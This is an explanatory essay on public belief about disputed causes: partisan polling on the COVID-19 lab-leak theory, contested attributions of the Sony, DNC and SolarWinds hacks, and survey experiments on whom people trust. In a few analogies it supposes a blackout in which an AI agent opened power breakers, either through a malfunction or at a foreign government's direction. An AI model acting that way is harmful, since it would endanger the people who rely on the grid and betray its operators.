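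| YouGov, March 4–7, 2023 | 1,500 | "definitely or probably true" that it originated from a lab in China | 85% | 53% | 32 |
| Morning Consult, March 31–April 2, 2023 | 2,200 | As in June 2021 | 62% | 37% | 25 |
| YouGov, May 23–26, 2025 | 1,660 | Definitely or probably true that it originated in a laboratory in China | 81% | 40% | 41 |
| Rasmussen Reports, May 10–12, 2026 | 1,060 likely voters | Likely that US officials joined a cover-up of China's role | 78% | 53% | 25 |

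Comparisons are safest between surveys by the same pollster. In YouGov's surveys, belief that the virus came from a laboratory rose in both parties from 2020 to 2023. It rose faster among Democrats, so the gap between the parties shrank from 39 points to 32. By May 2025 the gap had grown to 41 points, almost entirely because the share of Democrats who believed in a laboratory origin had dropped from 53% to 40%.

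That drop would be surprising if official statements simply persuaded people, because the CIA had come to favor a laboratory origin in January 2025 and the White House announced one as fact in April. Some Democrats may have trusted the laboratory explanation less because President Trump's government was promoting it, much as the suspicious group in the blackout example moved away from an official report. Others may have learned of the newer scientific evidence for the market. Two surveys taken two years apart aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

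### The puzzle of June 2021

Robert Blendon, the Harvard professor who designed the Politico poll, called its small partisan gap "unique" because his polls usually found a large one. He thought Biden's order had signaled to Democrats "that there might be something there", which would make it an elite cue. But Biden gave the order before either June poll began, and when Morning Consult asked again in August, its party figures had not changed. A cue strong enough to win over a fifth of Democrats in three weeks should have had some effect on the August figures.

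The two questionnaires differed in several ways. Morning Consult's wording here comes from its April 2023 survey, which offered the same two explanations as its 2021 survey.

| | Morning Consult | Politico–Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory answer | "spilled from a virology laboratory in Wuhan, China" | "A laboratory leak in China" |
| Animal answer | "moved naturally from animals, possibly originating with bats, to humans" | Human contact with an infected animal |
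| All adults choosing the laboratory | 46% | 52% |
| All adults choosing an animal | 26% | 28% |
| All adults choosing neither | 28% | 20% |

Morning Consult asked which explanation came closest to the respondent's opinion, "even if neither is exactly right", and offered "Don't know / No opinion" as a third answer. Its laboratory answer was also more specific than Politico's, naming the city and the type of laboratory. A Democrat with a vague suspicion about China might have accepted Politico's wording but rejected Morning Consult's.

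But a looser phrase should have attracted Republicans as well, and their share was 11 points lower in the Politico poll. Pressing undecided people for an answer doesn't explain the lower figure either, because it can only add to the share of a party that chooses the laboratory explanation. Nothing in the wording explains why one party's share was higher and the other's lower.

Chance can explain some of the difference. The Week's *Poll* gives the Politico survey's margin of error as 3.8 points, but that applies to the whole sample. If about 300 of the 1,009 people belonged to each party, the margin would be about 7 points for each party's figure and about 10 for the gap between them, so the true gap could have been as wide as 17 points. A similar calculation for Morning Consult's larger sample gives a gap of at least 33 points, so the two ranges still don't overlap.

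Pollsters also define parties differently. Some count independents who lean toward a party as members of it, and others do not. Such choices can change the size of the partisan gap. In Morning Consult's April 2023 survey, the gap on the same question was 25 points between people who called themselves Republicans and Democrats, and 34 points between people who had voted for Trump and Biden in 2020 (70% against 36%).

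The other polls from those weeks support Morning Consult's result. TIPP found a gap of 31 points and YouGov one of 34. Fox News found a gap of 38 points on a much stronger statement, that scientists had created the virus and it had leaked from a Chinese laboratory. 79% of Republicans agreed, as did 41% of Democrats. The 7-point gap was probably a fluke, because all four of these polls found gaps of 31 to 38 points with different wordings. That poll's wording and the way it sorted people into parties probably contributed.

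The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab* also reported the poll, replacing "China" with "Wuhan" as Townhall's headline had. *Raw data*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, later presented the poll as recent and concluded that there was no longer any partisan difference. Readers pointed out in the comments that the poll dated from 2021 and that surveys from 2023 showed a wide partisan gap.

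### How the question changes the answer

Five surveys from late May and June 2021 worded the question differently, but the national share blaming a laboratory ranged only from 46% to 60%. The share choosing a natural origin varied more, from 13% to 31%, and was lowest where respondents could choose among several laboratory explanations.

Of the 1,719 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Science Knowledge (ASK) survey, June 2-22, 2021* (2021), 20% said the COVID-19 virus was deliberately released from a Wuhan laboratory, 33% said it escaped accidentally "through carelessness or incompetence", 13% said it did not come from a laboratory there, and 34% said they were not sure. YouGov offered similar options in its 2021 survey, and again only 13% chose a natural origin in the wild.

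YouGov's answer options also separated kinds of laboratory origin that people usually lump together. Only 12% of Americans thought a natural virus had escaped by accident while researchers were examining it. Another 18% thought the virus was created in a laboratory and escaped by accident, and 24% thought it was created there and released on purpose. So of the 54% who chose a laboratory origin, more than three-quarters believed that researchers had made the virus, a claim that most US intelligence agencies rejected. It would have been accurate to report that most Americans accepted the "lab leak", but this would have greatly overstated their agreement with the agencies that favored a laboratory origin.

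More people endorse a laboratory origin when a poll asks about it alone than when they have to choose between it and an animal origin. In early March 2023, 53% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans told YouGov that a laboratory origin was definitely or probably true. Four weeks later, Morning Consult asked people to choose, and 37% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the laboratory, while 39% of Democrats chose animals. Someone who finds both explanations believable can call the laboratory origin "probably true" when asked about it alone.

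Whether most Democrats ever accepted a laboratory origin depends on the question asked. A small majority did in YouGov's 2023 survey and in the Politico poll, but the share never came close to half in Morning Consult's four surveys. Similarly, a pollster who asked after the blackout whether it was "probably true" that an AI system had caused it could find majorities in both parties, but could find a majority in only one if the question also offered a software fault as an alternative.

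Lack of exposure to the laboratory theory does not seem to explain the partisan gap in belief, at least by 2023. In June 2021, 46% of Republicans had heard "a lot" about the theory, compared with about a third of Democrats. By April 2023 the figures were 30% and 29%, but the parties were still 25 points apart in their beliefs.

### Certain or merely inclined

A combined figure for "definitely" and "probably" does not show how sure people are. According to a comment by one of the readers who objected to the Jabberwocking post, YouGov's March 2023 survey found that 54% of Republicans thought a laboratory origin was *definitely* true and 32% thought it *probably* true, compared with 16% and 38% of Democrats. A blog comment is a weak source, but its totals are within a point of those YouGov published.

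If the figures are right, the gap between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who said "definitely" was 38 points, compared with 32 for the combined answer. About six in ten Republicans who accepted a laboratory origin were certain of it, compared with about three in ten such Democrats. The share of Republicans who said "definitely" had risen sharply from 31% in May 2020, while the Democratic share had barely changed from 13%.

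The evidence available in 2023 justified no more than "probably" for either explanation. The Energy Department had just come to favor the laboratory explanation, but with low confidence. Some of the Republicans who said "definitely" may have been showing which side they were on. But even certainty that is partly for show has practical effects, because it leaves less room than "probably" does for a new study to change someone's mind.

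### Accident or attack

The parties also disagreed about intent, which decides whether a laboratory origin counts as an accident or a foreign attack.

In March 2020, Pew asked whether the virus had been developed intentionally or made by accident. According to the Washington Examiner's breakdown by party, 30% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats chose intentional development. Developing a virus intentionally is different from releasing it intentionally, but YouGov's 2021 survey asked about both together. In that survey, 39% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought the virus had been created in a laboratory and released on purpose. In March 2023, YouGov asked about release separately. Two-thirds of Republicans and 35% of Democrats thought the release was definitely or probably deliberate, while one in five Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought it was not.

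The share of Republicans endorsing deliberate release rose from 39% in 2021 to two-thirds in 2023, in under two years, but the change in question format probably accounts for much of the rise. Respondents in 2021 had to choose deliberate release over several other explanations, while those in 2023 only had to say whether it was likely. The gap between the parties is more reliable than the trend because it was wide both times.

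The same people's answers about intent can be hard to reconcile. In the Annenberg survey, 35% of adults said it was probably or definitely true that the Chinese government had created the virus as a biological weapon, up from 31% in April 2021. Yet only 20% of the same sample chose deliberate release. Some people may have pictured a weapon that leaked by accident, and others may have agreed with a dramatic statement without thinking much about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Public Trust in CDC, FDA, and Fauci Holds Steady, Survey Shows* (2021) found that people who relied on conservative outlets such as OAN were more likely to believe the weapon theory, while those who relied on mainstream media were more likely to reject it. People choose their media, so this doesn't show that the outlets changed anyone's mind.

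In YouGov's March 2023 survey, majorities of both parties accepted the same broad cause. But a typical Republican was certain of it and suspected an attack, while a typical Democrat who accepted it thought it only probable. After the blackout, two people could similarly agree that an AI agent had opened the breakers but disagree about whether it had malfunctioned or a foreign government had directed it to do so.

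### Suspicion of American officials

Blame extended beyond China to US officials. In June 2021, the pollster Scott Rasmussen found that 57% of voters thought US officials had probably tried to cover up the possibility that the virus was created in Wuhan. Among Republicans, the figure was 74% (Rasmussen, 2021, *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for June 28, 2021*). His survey of 1,200 registered voters has no connection with Rasmussen Reports, which he founded and left years earlier (*57% Think US Government Officials Actively Tried To Cover-up Lab Leak Theory*, 2021).

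Rasmussen Reports asked a similar question in May 2026, and 63% of likely voters suspected that some US officials had helped conceal China's role, including 53% of Democrats. The overall figure was 66% three years earlier. The firm also asked whether Anthony Fauci had told the truth about US funding for gain-of-function research, and 56% of Republicans said he had not, compared with 26% of Democrats.

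Readers have good reason to treat this firm's figures with caution. Its questions tend to name one explanation and ask how likely it is. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2021), from an earlier survey, includes "How likely is it that the COVID-19 virus originated in a Chinese laboratory?" and mentions no other origin. The headline figures also combine "very" and "somewhat" likely, so a respondent with a faint suspicion counts the same as one who is convinced.

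The firm also takes sides in its commentary. Rasmussen Reports' *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not Accidental* (2026) reported that 45% of adults, including 59% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, thought it likely that the pandemic was part of a secret plan by "global elites" to reduce the world's population. The article claimed that intelligence records released that month had "confirmed" the suspicions of many. Those records concerned Fauci and laboratory research, so they could not confirm a plan to reduce the population. Polling in which 45% of adults suspect such a plan probably exaggerates belief in a cover-up too, although the gap between the parties may be roughly right.

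In May 2025, YouGov asked a more neutral question about trust and found that 60% of Americans had little or no trust in what the US government said about the origins of COVID-19. Distrust was similar among Republicans (60%) and Democrats (55%), and highest among independents (66%). A month earlier, the White House had endorsed the explanation that 81% of Republicans believed, yet most Republicans still did not trust the government on the subject.

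Republicans and Democrats may have given the same answer for opposite reasons. Democrats could have been thinking of Trump's website, and Republicans of Fauci and the agencies that had dismissed the idea for years. Two years earlier, under Biden, trust had followed party much more closely. In Morning Consult's April 2023 survey, 64% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans had at least some trust in US intelligence agencies to be honest about the origins. The figures for the WHO were about 75% and 43%. It seems that when a party wins the presidency, the government can lose the trust of the party's opponents without regaining the trust of its supporters.

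### Opinion outside the United States

People outside the United States also blamed a laboratory, so American party politics cannot be the whole reason for the belief. In its August 2021 survey, Morning Consult also questioned 1,000 adults in each of seven other countries. About half of respondents in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Japan thought the pandemic had begun with an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Canadians and Singaporeans were roughly split between a laboratory accident and an animal origin, and Mexicans leaned toward an animal origin. Earlier Morning Consult polls in six European countries and Australia had found the laboratory explanation generally more popular than natural spillover.

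People who trusted the WHO did not always share its conclusions. Earlier in 2021, a joint study by the WHO and China had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Majorities in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia trusted the WHO to be honest about its investigation, yet about half of adults there blamed a laboratory. Many of them may not have heard what the study concluded. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, thought people had come to take the laboratory theory seriously because the media gave it so much attention, and he also pointed to China's record of hiding information. In Japan, trust and agreement were both low, as only 36% of adults trusted the WHO and only 16% favored a natural origin.

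### What people wanted done

Advocates expected belief in a laboratory origin to change policy. America's New Majority Project argued in *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, a page of political messaging based on YouGov's 2023 poll, that such a widespread belief made Americans more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research and a tougher posture toward China. This was a prediction, since the poll results it cited covered what people believed, not whether they would support either policy. Most voters may not have had a firm view of gain-of-function research, since 55% in Rasmussen Reports' May 2026 survey were not familiar with it and only 15% were very familiar with it.

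The two demands also depend on different versions of the laboratory story. A ban on gain-of-function research makes the most sense to someone who thinks researchers altered the virus. It would not have stopped a natural virus from infecting a careless fieldworker. Preventing that would take better protective equipment and stricter rules for collecting samples. Punishing China through sanctions or lawsuits is easiest to justify if the release was deliberate. If it was an accident, punishment has to be justified by negligence or by the secrecy afterward, and the secrecy would be a grievance even if the virus came from the market.

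A reader commenting on the Jabberwocking post proposed a different response for each possible origin. If the virus came from a laboratory, the reader wanted international standards for virus research, audits every three to five years, and no US money for laboratories that failed to qualify. If it came from an animal, the reader wanted governments to license the trade in wild animals and test live markets at random. Another reader replied that all of these measures were worth taking whichever explanation was right. The first agreed, but thought governments would not bother without proof. The second also feared that a finding against the laboratory would lead to attacks on people who looked Asian, and thought this danger outweighed the benefits of pursuing such a finding.

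Two anonymous readers don't represent public opinion, but their exchange illustrates a difference between demanding safety rules and demanding punishment. The chance of a future outbreak can justify safety rules for laboratories and markets regardless of how the last one began, whereas punishment requires a culprit. A lasting dispute over the cause should therefore obstruct punishment more than prevention, although in practice it can make both seem less urgent.

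Most Americans in both parties wanted the pandemic's origins investigated. In June 2021, 85% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats told Morning Consult that they supported a US inquiry. In the Politico poll later that month, 44% of Republicans called an investigation "extremely important", compared with 30% of Democrats. The public was also divided over who should run it. When Morning Consult asked in February 2023 whom people trusted to handle a congressional investigation, 40% chose the Democrats in Congress and 27% chose the Republicans, who by then controlled the House and were conducting one. About a week later, YouGov found that most Americans approved of the congressional investigation, but only 35% were at least somewhat confident that it would determine the origin accurately.

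## Three disputed cyberattacks: Sony, the Democratic National Committee and SolarWinds

Americans divided along party lines over the origin of COVID-19, but disputes about cyberattacks have not always been partisan. After the US government accused North Korea of hacking the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014, most of the vocal doubters were security specialists. After it accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016, the dispute became partisan and continued into 2025. In 2020 hackers broke into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds, and the president and his secretary of state pointed to different countries. In all three cases the public had to rely on others' claims about the cause, because the evidence was technical and the government kept much of it secret.

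### How investigators trace an attack

Investigators can trace a cyberattack to a machine, to the person who operated it, or to whoever is ultimately responsible. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* treats these as different findings that suit different purposes. The machine may belong to someone who doesn't know hackers are using it, and the hackers may or may not work for a government. Public disputes are mostly about who gave the orders, which is usually the hardest to establish.

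| Clue | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | Hackers often build new programs from their old ones | Other groups can copy the code, or both may use the same free tool |
| Infrastructure | The same servers or internet addresses appear in several attacks | Hackers can hijack other people's machines or hide behind them |
| Working patterns | Active hours and keyboard language suggest a location | Anyone can work odd hours or change a language setting |
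| Accounts and identities | An email account or alias connects separate attacks | Hackers can invent identities or steal accounts |
| Human sources and intercepted messages | They may reveal who ordered the attack | A source may lie, and outsiders can rarely check |

The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical operation carried out during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address and on a Cyrillic keyboard. Those clues would not show that the Russian government was responsible, because criminals and activists in Russia would leave the same traces, and a foreigner pretending to be Russian could fake them. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* counts reused identities among the most durable evidence. A forger can copy code fairly easily, but has much more trouble getting into an account that somebody else has used for years.

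The most persuasive evidence is often an intercepted message or a spy's report. If a government published it, the attackers would learn which phone line to stop using or which colleague to arrest. A government with strong secret evidence may therefore publish the same short statement as a government that is guessing.

### A forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malware disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It resembled programs that researchers attributed to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. One resemblance seemed especially strong. Microsoft's programming software leaves a hidden record in many programs of the tools used to build them. The record in the file-erasing part of the Olympics malware was identical to the one in a known Lazarus program. According to SecurityWeek, the record matched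 nothing else in the database of Kaspersky, a Russian security company.

Kaspersky's *The devil’s in the Rich header* explains how the company's researchers exposed the forgery. According to the hidden record, the malware was built with an old version of Microsoft's software, but it contained code that only a much newer version produces. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program. The researchers also found another copy of the malware, apparently built in a hurry after the attack, that still had its genuine record. Other specialists could repeat the comparison, so they did not have to trust a Russian company's word.

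This false flag was meant to mislead investigators. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of record for attribution before. The attackers relied on an expert being skilled enough to find it. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that a mistaken US accusation against North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war.

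Discovering the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the Olympics malware and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* gives as a motive the doping scandal that had stopped Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the indictment also accused the hackers of writing the code to look like the Lazarus Group's.

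### Sony Pictures, 2014

On November 24, 2014, malware wiped data at Sony Pictures and left thousands of its computers unusable. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace then published films, internal documents and executives' emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. On December 8 the group demanded that Sony stop the film. An online threat of terrorist attacks on moviegoers followed on December 16, and Sony canceled the Christmas release the next day.

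Unnamed officials were already blaming North Korea by then, although Fortune's *U.S. sees North Korea as culprit in Sony hack* (2014) said much remained unclear about its role. The FBI made the accusation official on December 19, and President Obama repeated it that day. The FBI's statement, which appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, gave three reasons:

- The malware shared lines of code, encryption methods and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware.
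- Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
- The tools resembled those that North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media outlets in 2013.

The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods". North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the US ambassador to the United Nations called "absurd", according to NDTV (2014).

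Many security specialists were unconvinced. Bruce Schneier, in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called the published evidence circumstantial and easy to fake. He pointed out that the hackers mentioned the film only after journalists had speculated about it, so they might have borrowed the North Korean story from the news. He also recalled the government's false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, when officials had asked the public to trust evidence it could not see. But he doubted that officials would make such a formal accusation without believing it.

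Others suspected insiders. Norse, a security company, argued that disgruntled people connected with Sony, including a former employee, had carried out the attack. Schneier doubted this, because an insider would not have needed all the hacking tools that the attackers used. Both companies had something to gain, though that does not show who was right. Norse could benefit from the publicity, and the official explanation, that a foreign state was responsible, might give Sony some protection from lawsuits over the stolen data.

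In January 2015, the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, which were North Korean. Skeptics replied that such addresses could be faked too. Taia Global, another security company, later claimed that Russian hackers were inside Sony's network, but its source was a Russian hacker who said he had worked for the Russian state. Even if Russian hackers were in the network, North Korean hackers could have been there too.

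Much better evidence came in September 2018, when prosecutors published charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*, investigators had traced a network of email accounts, social media accounts and aliases across several years of attacks. Some of the accounts and aliases used against Sony reappeared in attempts to hack American defense contractors, sometimes from North Korean internet addresses. The complaint also connected the hackers to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Around the time of the Sony attack, the hackers also targeted a British company making a drama about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea.

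An angry Sony employee would have had no obvious reason to attack that company, and a forger would have had to keep up the deception through years of unrelated crimes. The charges are still allegations. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that Park was believed to be in North Korea, out of reach of an American court. Seth Rogen, who co-directed the film, said in 2018 that he still didn't believe North Korea had done it.

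The general public seems to have accepted the official explanation almost immediately. GantNews reported that Americans in a CNN/ORC poll saw the events as terrorism by North Korea, and that nearly three-quarters called the country a serious threat. Pollsters interviewed 1,011 adults from December 18 to 21 (The Washington Times, 2014), so some answered before the FBI's announcement. They probably relied on leaks, the film's plot and what they already thought of North Korea, since few could have judged the code.

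### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) runs the Democratic Party's national organization. In the spring of 2016 it called in the security company CrowdStrike, which found two groups of hackers in the DNC's network. One had been there since at least the summer of 2015 and the other since April 2016. Emails and documents stolen from Democrats became public during that year's presidential campaign, many of them through the website WikiLeaks. They embarrassed the party's candidate, Hillary Clinton.

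On June 14, 2016, the DNC and CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for the breach, and several other security companies agreed. Two senior Democrats in Congress accused Russia in September, but the Obama administration did not do so until October 7, a month before the election, when it published a short statement. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (Florian Egloff, 2020) attributes much of the delay to officials' fear of appearing to interfere in the election.

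In January 2017 US intelligence agencies published a fuller assessment. They had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that he had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. The agencies did not assess whether the campaign had changed the result.

The hackers themselves disputed the attribution. The day after CrowdStrike's announcement, someone calling himself "Guccifer 2.0" claimed to be a lone hacker and published stolen files as proof. RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster, spread his story. US prosecutors later said that GRU officers had invented him. A denial like North Korea's gives doubters little evidence, but Guccifer 2.0 gave them another suspect who had real documents.

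Trump, then the Republican candidate, said in a September debate that the hacker could be Russia, China or a 400-pound person. In December, as president-elect, he said the intelligence agencies had "no idea". In January 2017 he said he thought Russia was responsible, but he later returned to his doubts. He changed his position several times but mostly encouraged his supporters to doubt that Russia was responsible.

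Several rival theories held that an insider had leaked the files. In 2017 *The Nation* publicized an argument that someone had copied them too quickly for the theft to have happened over the internet. But someone could have made that copy after the theft. A conspiracy theory named the leaker as Seth Rich, a young DNC employee who had been shot dead in Washington in July 2016. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation found no support for it. Skeptics had a better point about the servers. The FBI had not taken the machines themselves and had relied on copies from CrowdStrike, which was working for the DNC, and this was a reason to want independent evidence.

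Prosecutors supplied some evidence in July 2018, when Mueller charged twelve GRU officers. The indictment named the officers and described their work in detail. It alleged, for example, that they had used a Moscow server to search for odd English phrases a few hours before Guccifer 2.0 used the same phrases in his first post. That evidence did not come from CrowdStrike's copies of the DNC servers. Three days after the indictment, Trump stood beside Putin in Helsinki and said he saw no reason why it would be Russia. The next day he said he had meant "wouldn't". In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, endorsed the January 2017 assessment with support from both parties.

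Polls from late 2016 onward repeatedly found Democrats much more likely than Republicans to say that Russia had interfered. Many Republicans agreed that it had, but very few thought it had changed the result, while many Democrats thought so. Asking people only whether Russia "interfered in the election" can lead them to answer also whether it changed the result. Some Republicans may have said no because they took the question to suggest that Trump had not really won.

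The argument resumed in July 2025, during Trump's second term. CIA Director John Ratcliffe released an internal review of the 2017 assessment. It criticized the rushed schedule and the unusual involvement of agency heads, and it questioned the high confidence in the judgment that Putin had wanted to help Trump. Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released records that she said revealed a "treasonous conspiracy" by Obama's officials. Several of the records stated that Russia had not changed the result by hacking election systems. She then released a report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee, which also criticized the finding about Putin's preference.

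These releases bear very differently on the separate claims that people call "Russian interference":

| Claim | Position in 2017–2018 | What the 2025 releases added |
|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers broke into the DNC | The government accused Russia and charged GRU officers | No evidence of another culprit |
| Putin wanted to help Trump win | CIA and FBI had high confidence, NSA moderate | Serious criticism of the evidence and the process |
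| Russia changed vote counts | The 2017 assessment did not claim this | Records that agreed it had not happened |

The criticism of the second claim deserves attention because a rushed process can produce an overconfident judgment, but it is not evidence that somebody else hacked the DNC. The records on vote counts also did not contradict the 2017 assessment, though someone who remembered only the word "interference" could easily have thought they did.

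### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells software that large organizations use to manage their computer networks. Hackers secretly added code to its updates, so customers who installed an update also gave the hackers a way in. The security company FireEye publicly reported the operation in December 2020. It had lasted nine months by then, according to American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution*. About 18,000 customers had received the altered software, but the hackers exploited far fewer, including nine federal agencies.

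On December 18 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in a radio interview that the Russians were "pretty clearly" responsible. The next day President Trump, who had lost the November election, wrote on Twitter that journalists were exaggerating the attack and that China might have been responsible. He also suggested, without evidence, that the attack might have affected voting machines. Attorney General William Barr agreed with Pompeo two days later. Russia denied involvement.

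On January 5, 2021, while Trump was still in office, the FBI and three other agencies announced that the SolarWinds hackers were "likely Russian in origin" and seemed to be gathering intelligence. In April the Biden administration named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, with high confidence and imposed sanctions. Officials published technical advice for defenders but little of the evidence that identified the SVR, so skeptics had no more to examine than those who doubted the government's account of the Sony attack in 2014.

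Even so, no lasting movement formed around the China theory. Prominent Republicans in Congress had also blamed Russia, and Trump left office a month after his tweet. He offered no evidence and seldom returned to the subject. His supporters had heard conflicting cues from the president and his closest colleagues, whereas they had heard the claims in the 2016 dispute repeated for years.

### How secrecy leaves room for rival accounts

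Egloff studied what happens after a government publicly blames someone for a cyberattack. If the government explains little, others can more easily promote their own accounts. Attackers can deny everything or invent another culprit, people who already distrust the authorities can propose their own explanations, and companies can use the dispute to advertise themselves. Governments friendly to the attacker can join in, as Russia did when it defended North Korea over Sony. Years later, several competing accounts remain, and some people conclude that nobody can ever know who is behind a cyberattack, which helps future attackers.

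He draws on work by Marcus Schulzke, who argued that people dislike uncertainty after a threatening event and settle on an explanation before investigators have one. When few facts are available, the news gives more weight to politicians' accounts, and old hostilities make some culprits seem obvious. An official story about a small group plotting in secret also has much the same form as a conspiracy theory, so people find it harder to tell good explanations from bad ones.

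Egloff thinks that publishing more evidence backfired over Sony, because each clue the FBI released gave skeptics something specific to explain away. But the problem may have been that the FBI published only part of its evidence. Its three clues in 2014 were the kind that a forger could copy, whereas the 2018 charges described hundreds of connections that had to fit together. Indictments have become a common way to publish this sort of detail. Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment*, counted more than a dozen since 2014 that implicated foreign states in cyberattacks, including ten in 2018. However, indictments tend to come long after people have made up their minds, and the defendants rarely appear in court to contest them.

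Governments have also condemned cyberattacks together. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya, disguised as ransomware, spread from Ukraine around the world. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publicly condemned it, and several named the Russian military. Having five governments involved made the condemnation sound more convincing, but they share intelligence with each other, so their statements did not reflect five separate investigations. Egloff notes that New Zealand had not assessed the evidence independently and that Canada blamed only "actors in Russia". After a 2016 attack on a defense company, Switzerland had instead published a detailed technical report without naming a culprit.

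Egloff wants universities in several countries to examine attributions because universities have less at stake than governments or security companies. Eichensehr's *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* calls for legal standards for the evidence behind public accusations against states. Both proposals would do more to persuade people who distrust the government than people who reject the conclusion itself. Egloff and Smeets point out in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that publishing information doesn't automatically have a political effect, because people must first recognize that it has exposed something.

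### Why Sony divided experts and the DNC hack divided parties

One possible reason is that blaming North Korea hurt neither party politically. Gallup found in February 2015 that 87% of Americans viewed North Korea unfavorably and 9% favorably. Republicans criticized Obama's response as weak without disputing that North Korea was responsible. The people with a stake in the answer were security specialists, who expect claims to come with data, and companies with reputations to build. In 2016, by contrast, the stolen emails had hurt Clinton and helped Trump, so blaming Russia invited the further claim that Trump owed his victory to a foreign government.

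Prosecutors attributed NotPetya to the GRU, the same Russian agency they blamed for the DNC hack. Trump's own administration accused the GRU over NotPetya in 2018 and charged its officers in 2020, and Republican leaders did not defend the agency. Hostility or sympathy toward Russia therefore cannot fully explain the partisan split over the DNC hack. The accusation became partisan when it involved an American election. The 2025 releases fit this explanation, since they focused on the finding that embarrassed Trump most, that Putin wanted to help him, and gave much less attention to who had broken into the network.

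But the government also took longer to name a culprit in the Democratic National Committee case. The FBI blamed North Korea within four weeks of the Sony attack, while the Obama administration waited almost four months after CrowdStrike's announcement to blame Russia. During those months, Guccifer 2.0 and Trump could offer other explanations without an official finding against them. Trump also kept raising doubts for years, and no politician of similar standing did so over Sony. A party's interest in the answer may matter mainly because it gives leaders a reason to keep disputing it. SolarWinds suggests that a single remark from a president is not enough to divide the public by party when his colleagues contradict him and the answer does his party little harm.

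Three cases cannot separate these causes, and the national polls on Sony could hide a modest partisan gap. Survey experiments can test the causes separately by changing the culprit, the speaker and the evidence one at a time. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that technical difficulty alone makes a dispute partisan. The Sony evidence was as obscure to most people as anything in the DNC case, but most of them accepted the official answer. Rasmussen Reports' *Americans Favor U.S. Involvement If North Korea Was Behind Sony Attacks* found that 58% of adults wanted the United States to get more involved if investigators proved North Korea's guilt. The survey ran on December 18 and 19, 2014, almost four years before prosecutors published their detailed case.

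## Experiments on whom the public believes about cyberattacks

In survey experiments on whom people believe about cyberattacks, researchers describe an attack to randomly chosen groups, give each group a different suspect or accuser, and compare the answers. Republicans and Democrats respond to expert evidence more similarly than the polls suggest. But people want to retaliate on weaker evidence when they already distrust the suspect, and anger can make them more certain than the evidence justifies.

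### Independent experts and intelligence agencies

Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, examined how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. They collected survey data and ran two experiments on how hearing from partisan figures, intelligence agencies and independent observers outside government affected people's confidence in the attribution and their support for retaliation.

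Republicans and Democrats disagreed in the survey, especially over how much of a threat Russia posed in cyberspace. Yet in the first experiment, they responded similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution. Their responses differed when the experiment connected attribution to retaliation. Donald Trump was president at the time, and Democrats seemed to adjust their answers to avoid endorsing his proposal. For example, a Democrat who thought a country was guilty might not have said so if it sounded like permission for Trump to act.

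In the second experiment, the two parties again responded alike to evaluations from intelligence agencies and independent experts, and both parties were much more willing to believe the independent experts. If the same is true after the imagined blackout, a team of outside engineers would persuade more people in each party than an intelligence agency that reached the same conclusion.

However, part of this effect came from the label "independent", which participants had no reason to question. In a real dispute, people argue about whether the expert is independent. CrowdStrike was outside the government when it blamed Russia for the Democratic National Committee hack, but it was working for the Democrats.

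Leal and Musgrave concluded that the division over Russia looked more like partisan cheerleading than sincere belief. The Democrats' reluctance to endorse Trump's proposal supports this, because it suggests that some chose their answers for political effect. The similar responses to experts are weaker evidence, since people can respond similarly to an expert and still sincerely disagree.

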